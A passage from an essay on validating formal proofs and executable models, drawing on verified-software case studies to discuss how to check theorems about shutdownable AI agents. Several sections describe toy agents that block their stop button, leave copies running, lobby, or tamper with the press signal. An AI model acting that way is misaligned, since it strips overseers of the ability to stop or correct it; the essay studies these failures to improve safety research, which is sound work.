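| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Policies that the Rust validator accepts cause no type errors | 3 |
| Printing a policy and parsing it again gives the same policy | 6 |
| The same, after automatic formatting | 2 |

Only the ten bugs in the first two rows came from comparing the versions. A disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong. In one case the Lean model wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address, so the fault was in the version the team had proved things about. In another, the versions measured string length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it confused users. If one shutdown model counted a blocked press as a press and another didn't, the mismatch would likewise expose a question the author had not settled.

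While writing proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator. Lean accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that it always finishes, and while writing that proof the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Random testing missed this bug because those inputs were extremely unlikely to come up. The team found the other three bugs during the proof about type errors.

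Eight of the 21 bugs found by testing were in parsing and formatting, which have no Lean model. Three others violated the type-error property, and the team found them before it finished proving that property. The proof might have exposed those three too. For both reasons, the totals of 21 and 4 don't show that testing is five times as effective as proof.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three, including the endless loop, appeared only on inputs the generators were unlikely to produce. Another three appeared only on malformed input, which the generators did not produce systematically. The remaining three were in functions that nobody had tested.

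Tests of a shutdown model are most likely to miss ties between actions. Suppose a generator picks four whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random: the rewards for working, for blocking and for running in period 2, and ten times q. Working and blocking tie in 408 of the 14,641 combinations, but in 231 of those either the human never presses or the agent has nothing to lose from a press. That leaves interesting ties in only 1.2% of the inputs, and with finer numbers the share would be close to zero. A better generator would choose the other three numbers first and then set the reward for blocking so that the two actions tie.

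Running the model takes little time. AWS reports that a test takes an average of 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, and that checking all the proofs and compiling the model takes 185 seconds. The team releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. This rule matters for theorems about agents too, because an author who improves a simulator after finishing the proof can easily forget to update the theorem.

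### A thousand trillion real decisions

Amazon used a different combination for the engine that decides, more than a billion times a second, whether to allow a request to its cloud services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the company replaced the old engine, which was written in Java. Its engineers worked out a specification from the old code and documentation and wrote it in Dafny so that it could run. They then wrote a faster implementation in Dafny, proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification, and translated it into Java with a compiler they had built for the purpose.

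This link between specification and implementation is stronger than Cedar's, because a proof covers every input. But it doesn't show that the specification matched the old engine, whose behaviour customers depended on. To check the specification, the engineers proved 52 properties they expected it to have, and also ran it and the old engine on the same inputs to compare them. Generated inputs revealed 13 differences in an early version.

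Throughout 2023, the engineers ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, starting with 0.1% of them and gradually increasing to all of them. This exposed seven more mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. In one case, the engineers had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, thinking nobody needed such precision, but this sometimes changed the decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days' worth at a billion a second.

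The project took four years, and testing and validation made up about a third of the effort. Unrelated changes to the code or tools often broke the proofs, which delayed deployment by as much as 14 days.

A shutdown theorem has no equivalent of the old engine. An author can compare two models of an agent with each other, but has no record of correct decisions to check either model against.

### Checking recorded traces

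In trace checking, the program records each state and action, and a checker tests whether the specification allows each step. This does not require a second version of the program that produces its own answers. Amazon's PObserve checks logs from running systems this way. Trace checking detects behaviour that the specification forbids, but not allowed behaviour that the program never shows.

In a model of an agent, the checker also has to test whether each action was optimal. Suppose that at q = 0.5 the simulator records that the agent worked, the human pressed the button, and the agent stopped. The rules of the button model allow every step of this trace, so a checker that tests only the rules accepts it, even though the optimal agent would have blocked the button. The checker should recalculate the value of each available action in every recorded state and report any chosen action that was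 not optimal.

Probabilities need a separate test. If a bug makes the human press 60% of the time instead of 50%, each individual trace is still possible, so we can detect the bug only by measuring how often the human presses over many runs. Such a bug could easily change what the agent ought to do.

### Model checking and proof in one tool

Veil, a framework inside Lean, combines model checking with proof. The user describes a system's states and steps once, searches for a trace that violates a property, and, if the search finds none, tries to prove the property. Zave also combined model checking with proof for Chord, but the Alloy model and the hand proof were separate, and nobody could check automatically that they agreed.

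Like TLA+, Veil suits shutdown problems where the order of events is the hard part, and an author would first have to calculate which actions are optimal and remove the others. If the definitions that do this are also in Lean, the author can prove the calculation correct. *LeanLTL* (2025) presents a prototype library for stating and proving properties of behavior over time, such as "after every press, the agent is eventually off".

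### Botworld

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have been pairing programs with proofs since at least 2014. One early program was Botworld, which simulates a grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Soares (2014) published a version of its code, written in the programming language Haskell, in *Illiterate Botworld*. *Exploring Botworld* explains that Botworld was meant to be a concrete system for studying how a given agent deals with a given situation.

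*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes rebuilding Botworld in higher-order logic, where a proof assistant can reason about it. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted a robot that could replace itself with a better one and prove that the replacement was safe. A complex, untrusted part of the robot would suggest each action with a proof that the action was no worse than a default, and a simple, trusted part would check the proof.

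The robot must trust its successor's proofs, which is difficult to justify formally. Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a partial solution in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* that relies on strong additional assumptions from set theory.

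The robot remained unfinished. By 2017 the project had a formal version of Botworld, a design and a partial proof. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that the rest would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. One obstacle was that CakeML, the verified programming language they used, did not yet let a program run code it received while running, which the robot has to do. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues later added this ability in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023).

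### Programs for modal agents

A program for checking theorems about agents worked much better on another problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are programs and can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

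If each program simply ran the other to see what it does, neither would ever finish. Barasz and colleagues instead describe such programs by formulas in a logic of provability, and call them modal agents. A computer can work out the result in steps. At step 0, it treats every claim of the form "X is provable" as true. At each later step, it treats the claim as true only if X held at all earlier steps. The actions eventually stop changing, and the last ones are the answer:

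| Match | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The table shows what the program named first does. Unlike FairBot, PrudentBot also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Two members of the group confirmed the paper's results with a program they wrote that uses this kind of calculation.

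But the formulas stand for agents that can search through infinitely many proofs, and no real program can do that. Barasz and colleagues call this substitution a "bait-and-switch". They justify it by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, so programs with suitable limits should behave the same way.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean to study programs that search only for proofs up to a given length. Their version of FairBot still cooperates with itself when the limit is high enough. Other matches are harder to analyze because sometimes a program cooperates only because its search for a proof failed, and its opponent then has to prove that failure within the same limit. Whether such a proof is short enough depends on an open problem in logic. For two pairs of the eight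 programs in their main comparison, they could prove only that the match has one result if such a proof fits within the limit and a different result if it doesn't.

They also proved these results instead of running the programs, because a complete search for proofs, though finite, would take far too long. A shared set of definitions may therefore still be impractical to run. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a similar Lean library with nine programs and 45 results. An AI system proved 40 of those results again without help.

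### No machine-checked shutdown theorem yet

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof of a corrigibility or shutdown theorem. Holtman, Thornley and Nayebi give their proofs in ordinary mathematics, and Conitzer labels both the theorem and its proof informal. Wang and Liu have a grant to produce proofs in Lean, but they have yet to do the work.

There are several related results. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem in Lean. It also defines an AI with aligned preferences, partly by requiring that the AI avoid catastrophic outcomes. A theorem could start from this definition, but the definition doesn't show that any particular design satisfies it. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean to study a wrapper that makes AI agents' commitments to cooperate binding.

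An author of a shutdown theorem could copy useful practices from two papers on self-improving agents. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives examples beside its Lean theorems to show that the theorems are not vacuous, and marks the statistical claims that it assumes without proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports separately whether the Lean files compile, which axioms they use, and how much of the paper they cover. It says that the coverage is still incomplete.

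Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. Duclaux and colleagues produced about 159,000 lines of Lean in two months, and AI agents wrote most of them. Pegden describes an AI system that formalised a new combinatorics paper in about two days, using roughly a third of a ChatGPT subscription's weekly allowance. In earlier experiments, a single wrong definition buried in the files had often undermined every theorem the AI was meant to prove. Pegden's system therefore lists the definitions each main theorem depends on and waits for a person to approve them before it writes any proofs.

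For one of the paper's main theorems, the reader had to read the statement and two definitions. A shutdown theorem would probably require more reading, since the reader has to approve the definitions of the agent, the human, the button and "off". Kumar and Fallenstein thought in 2017 that proofs about AI were premature because the specifications were still unclear. The competing definitions of a shutdownable agent suggest that unclear specifications are still part of why such proofs are premature.

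Thornley's Second Theorem would be a convenient place to start. It needs no real numbers, and the search through the 13 rankings of three trajectories could use the same Lean definition of a preference as the general proof.

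## What a running model cannot show

If a proof and a program share definitions, they describe the same agent. But the program covers only a limited number of cases, and each case contains only what the author put into the model. A proof or a test of the real system can sometimes make up for these limits, but only partly for agents.

### Small cases

Alloy, the language Zave used to model Chord, checks a claim only up to a size chosen by the user, called the scope. A scope of 3 allows at most three objects of each kind. Users justify such low limits with the small-scope hypothesis, which Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* gives as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". Daniel Jackson, who created Alloy, described it as an observation about many models, not as a theorem. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion on the Alloy users' forum, one user finds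 a scope of 3 to 5 surprisingly low, and another explains that the number of combinations grows too fast to go much higher. The earlier search for an agent's preferences among three trajectories had 64 relations to check. Four trajectories would give 4,096, five about a million, and seven more than four trillion.

The industrial cases fit the hypothesis. One Alice and one Bob were enough to expose Lowe's attack, and Zave's draft models produced no new counterexamples beyond six nodes. But people can only find errors at sizes they can search, so these cases would probably not include an error that needs 40 nodes. Coppit, Yang and colleagues make a similar point in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* about testing a program on every valid input up to some size. Early research suggested this could find faults in small systems with simple inputs, but its value for larger systems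 was unclear.

The hypothesis concerns the number of objects in a model and is a poor guide to quantities such as time and probability. In the version of the three-action button model with n later periods, an agent that faces a press with probability 0.001 first prefers to block its button at n = 101. An author who tried every horizon up to 50 periods would always see the agent leave its button alone.

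Induction can prove a result for every horizon. Suppose an agent stopped with n periods left receives 10n in compensation. With one period left, as before, working is worth 12 and blocking 11. Each extra period adds 10 to both values, so working stays ahead by 1 for every n. A few runs would suggest this pattern (12 and 11, then 22 and 21, then 32 and 31), but the induction step is needed to show that it continues.

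A proof can sometimes show that checking small cases is enough. Momtahan describes a theorem that gives a threshold scope for certain Alloy formulas. If a formula has no counterexample at the threshold, it has none at any size. No procedure can settle every claim that Alloy can express, so such a theorem can cover only some of them.

Arguments of this kind about agents are easiest to make for impossibility results, such as Thornley's Second Theorem. A design that works in a small case may still fail in a larger one, as Harms's formula did when the model included a third outcome.

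### What the state leaves out

In the second check, an agent that left a copy of itself running looked the same as a safe agent until the model had a variable for copies. Software with machine-checked proofs has the same weakness. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search of more than eight months for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all keep copies of data on several servers.

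| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code or libraries connecting the proved part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server erases its old backup before it has saved the new one |
| Specification | 2 | A server may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover crashes |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

Many of the 11 bugs in the first row came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using the receiving server. The developers replied that their guarantee holds if communication has the properties they had stated. Their reply is correct and resembles Needham's defence of the 1978 protocol.

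Another bug was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was helping the first one catch up. The proof did not cover memory use, and a search of small cases would not have included a backlog that long.

The bugs in the specifications caused no wrong behaviour at the time, but they would have let a faulty system pass. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the proof still succeeded. IronFleet's developers said they had known that the specification didn't cover this and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, a check in a sample program repeated the condition that guarded it, so it could never fail.

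The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. When the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported that any program was correct, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Fonseca and colleagues recommend regularly giving a verifier something it should reject. Someone proving a shutdown theorem could give the checker the false claim that an agent which ignores a received press is off afterwards, and make sure the checker rejects it.

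These results are still good evidence that proof helps. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's reports on four widely used systems without such proofs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems are much larger and do much more. But they plausibly explain the difference in protocol bugs by noting that a proved component can violate its property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has another that hides it.

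The study also presents a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One part tests Verdi's connecting code without the proved code, and another duplicates messages, reorders them and interrupts disk writes. The equivalent for a shutdown theorem would be to test the actual button, the wire and the switch that cuts the power, including what happens when each one fails.

A more recent case is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the fuzzing wouldn't learn that the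 code was verified and give up. In almost 106 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no specification and no theorems. A 156-byte file could list the size of its data as several exabytes, and the program would request that much memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then has room for 23 bytes but tries to read far more into it. Every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026 had this fault. Lean's proofs assume the runtime is correct, so no theorem about compression could have revealed the fault.

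In both studies, people found the faults by running or examining the real system. Someone who proves a shutdown theorem usually has no real system to run, and running one may be dangerous if the theorem concerns a very capable agent.

### Whether specifications should run at all

In 1989 Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones argued that specifications should not be executable, because executability forces an author to add algorithmic detail and limits what a specification can express. They wanted specifications to be able to describe even problems no program can solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. They added that proving a general property is much more powerful than running test cases, and that a program may return one result where the specification should allow several.

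Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, answered Hayes and Jones by rewriting many of their examples in executable form. They had defined the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both, without giving a way to find it. Fuchs's version tries every number up to the first of the two. This is slow, but it stays close to the definition and needs no clever algorithm.

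Another example was the infinite sequence of numbers whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. No program can finish listing them, so Fuchs listed those up to 20. The list starts at 2, although 1 has no prime factors at all and so also meets the definition. A reader can notice this discrepancy in one line of output, whether or not anyone meant to exclude 1.

Fuchs was less convincing about square roots. Hayes and Jones had specified an approximate root by its distance from the exact root, which is a real number. Fuchs objected that a specification must show how to construct what it describes, and this one did not show how to calculate the root. His demand is reasonable for software that somebody has to build, but mathematicians often prove useful things about objects they cannot construct, and a theorem about agents may refer to the best of infinitely many policies.

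Better tools have weakened the practical objection. *Agile Specifications* (2009) mentions a prototype that runs programs containing logical specifications, something Hayes and Jones had considered infeasible. But when a statement covers infinitely many cases, even faster tools cannot run them all.

Hayes and Jones seem to be right that a theorem about agents should not be limited to what a program can run, and Fuchs seems to be right that running it helps to check it. A typical theorem covers every environment in some class. With no chance events and only three actions, there are 64 possible sets of rules for moving between two states, 19,683 for three states and about 16.8 million for four. Once probabilities and rewards can take any value, there are infinitely many. Restricting the theorem to environments that a program can list would therefore leave out most of what it covers. Fuchs conceded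 that a finite number of test cases cannot predict a system's general behaviour. An author should therefore state the theorem in full and run particular instances.

The complaint about unnecessary detail is weaker here than in ordinary software, because the meaning of a shutdown theorem depends on details such as whether the human can press a blocked button. The complaint about single results does apply, because a program that prints one optimal action does not show any ties. Fuchs's remedy, which also works for agents, is to have the program return every result the specification allows, as it did when a sorting specification allowed two orders.

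### Whether the property deserves its name

In an online discussion of Holtman's first paper, Alexander Turner raised two objections that no simulation could settle. He had read only about six pages and was mainly judging the abstract, but neither objection depends on the rest of the paper.

Turner thought Holtman had shown only that an agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Holtman broadly agreed and saw nothing unusual in this, since mathematicians often give everyday words formal meanings. He had expected readers to connect the word "corrigible" with the list of desiderata from 2015. He later found that people used it for many different things, and he has tried to avoid it in more recent papers.

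I think Turner is right about the risk and Holtman about the mathematics. In work on whether optimal agents seek power, Turner writes "POWER" in capitals for the formal quantity and argues separately that it resembles power in the usual sense. Anyone who proves a shutdown theorem could do the same, or use a plainer name such as "off after an attempted press". Running agents that meet one definition but not a rival one helps show what a property includes, but people still have to decide whether that is what they want.

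Turner also objected that the model takes the event "button pressed" for granted. A real agent might receive only a signal that is 0 or 1. Turner asked how AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, would distinguish worlds where a human presses the button from worlds where a rock falls on it.

Holtman replied that his design does not try to distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock hitting it. Any press stops the agent. He did not trust a learned system to make that distinction in every emergency, and preferred to accept an occasional accidental shutdown. This is a good answer for the rock, but it doesn't cover the opposite case, in which a human presses the button and the signal stays at 0, perhaps because the agent has interfered with it. Checking the property about attempted presses in a model would detect this.

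No toy model can show whether a trained system represents the button as the theorem assumes. Holtman pointed out that existing AI systems recognise simple inputs such as stop buttons reliably. For systems that learn their own model of the world, he suggested testing them in the conditions where they will operate and then keeping those conditions from changing, for example by confining the agent to a factory. Turner doubted that this would work for artificial general intelligence, because people might not survive the tests.

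### Agents inside the world, and agents that don't maximise

In most simulators, the agent's reasoning happens outside the simulated world, so it takes no simulated time and nothing in that world can read or damage it. A real agent runs on a computer that other people and machines can inspect, and it has to predict a world that includes itself. Holtman's simulated agent makes its predictions by running a perfect copy of its world, which a real agent cannot do.

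An author can move parts of the agent into the model. Holtman did this with the reward function, which let him find the bribe and the virtual self-sabotage. Moving other parts, such as the agent's memory or planning method, might well reveal further problems. But the program that calculates the optimal action always stays outside the model. Holtman has said his main remaining questions are about how to match the model and its constraints to things that people can or should build.

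A trained system may also have a different goal from the one in the theorem, or no consistent goal at all. This matters for results that rely on assumptions about the agent's goals, such as the result that it has no incentive to block the button. But in the basic button model, "the agent is off after a received press" holds whatever the agent wants, because the button stops it automatically.

For results about incentives, an author can at least report how large an error the agent can make before its choice changes. At q = 0.05, working is worth 0.5 more than blocking, so an agent still works if it misjudges each value by less than 0.25. With Holtman's compensation, working is worth 1 more than every other action at every q, which raises that limit to 0.5. These margins cover an agent that calculates imperfectly but not one with a different goal, and running the model doesn't show how likely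 a different goal is.

### When feedback runs out

Harms objects more generally to making an agent safe by repeatedly finding and fixing its faults. He compares it to building an engine that makes a grinding noise. The engineers may take it apart and replace pieces until the noise stops, without fixing the underlying problem. They can then use the engine and see whether it breaks, but if a very capable AI fails in use, the result could be an irreversible catastrophe.

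The developers would then have to rely on warning signs before deployment, and each repair may remove the sign without removing the fault. Harms expects these signs to disappear well before an agent is corrigible enough to remain so when its circumstances or its understanding of the world change. He thinks a good theory of how minds work could help. Someone who understands engines knows to check the exhaust for a wrong mixture of air and fuel, and can predict the stresses an engine will face. He fears that without such a theory of minds, developers would produce agents that look safer and safer but aren't safe.

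A running model partly avoids this problem because its failures are harmless. Listing 81 policies shows that Harms's own formula rewards ruining the world, without anyone having to deploy anything. This feedback can help build the understanding that Harms considers missing, and it may catch a bad objective before anyone trains an agent on it. But it is feedback about the theory, so it cannot detect whether a trained agent has learned something other than the objective.

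Once a designer has adjusted a design until it passes every scenario in a toy model, those scenarios are much weaker evidence that the design is safe. Holtman's improved agent passed in the original car factory but lobbied again once he made the people more realistic. It would help to have someone else write a few scenarios and keep them from the designer until the design is finished. This gives at least one more round of real feedback, but those scenarios also become weaker evidence once the designer revises the design in response.

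### False confidence

A passing simulation can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, and the author's checks catch 90% of planted faults. If real faults resemble the planted ones, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 9%. But if half of all real faults involve something the model leaves out, the checks catch only 45% of them, and the chance of a fault after a pass is still about 35%.

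I made up these numbers, but a share of one half may not be pessimistic. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. An author can learn little about this share by planting faults, because an author can only plant a fault in something the model includes.

How much harm this does depends on what people would have done otherwise. An author who would have published the proof alone is better off with the simulation, since 35% is lower than 50%. An operator who would have kept the agent switched off, but deploys it after a convincing demonstration, may be much worse off. A trace in which the agent stops on command is easy to understand and remember, so people may find it more persuasive than a page of algebra, even if both cover the same two periods. An author can reduce this risk by also publishing a list of what the model leaves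 out and the failures, such as the run at q = 0.5 in which the agent without compensation blocks its button.
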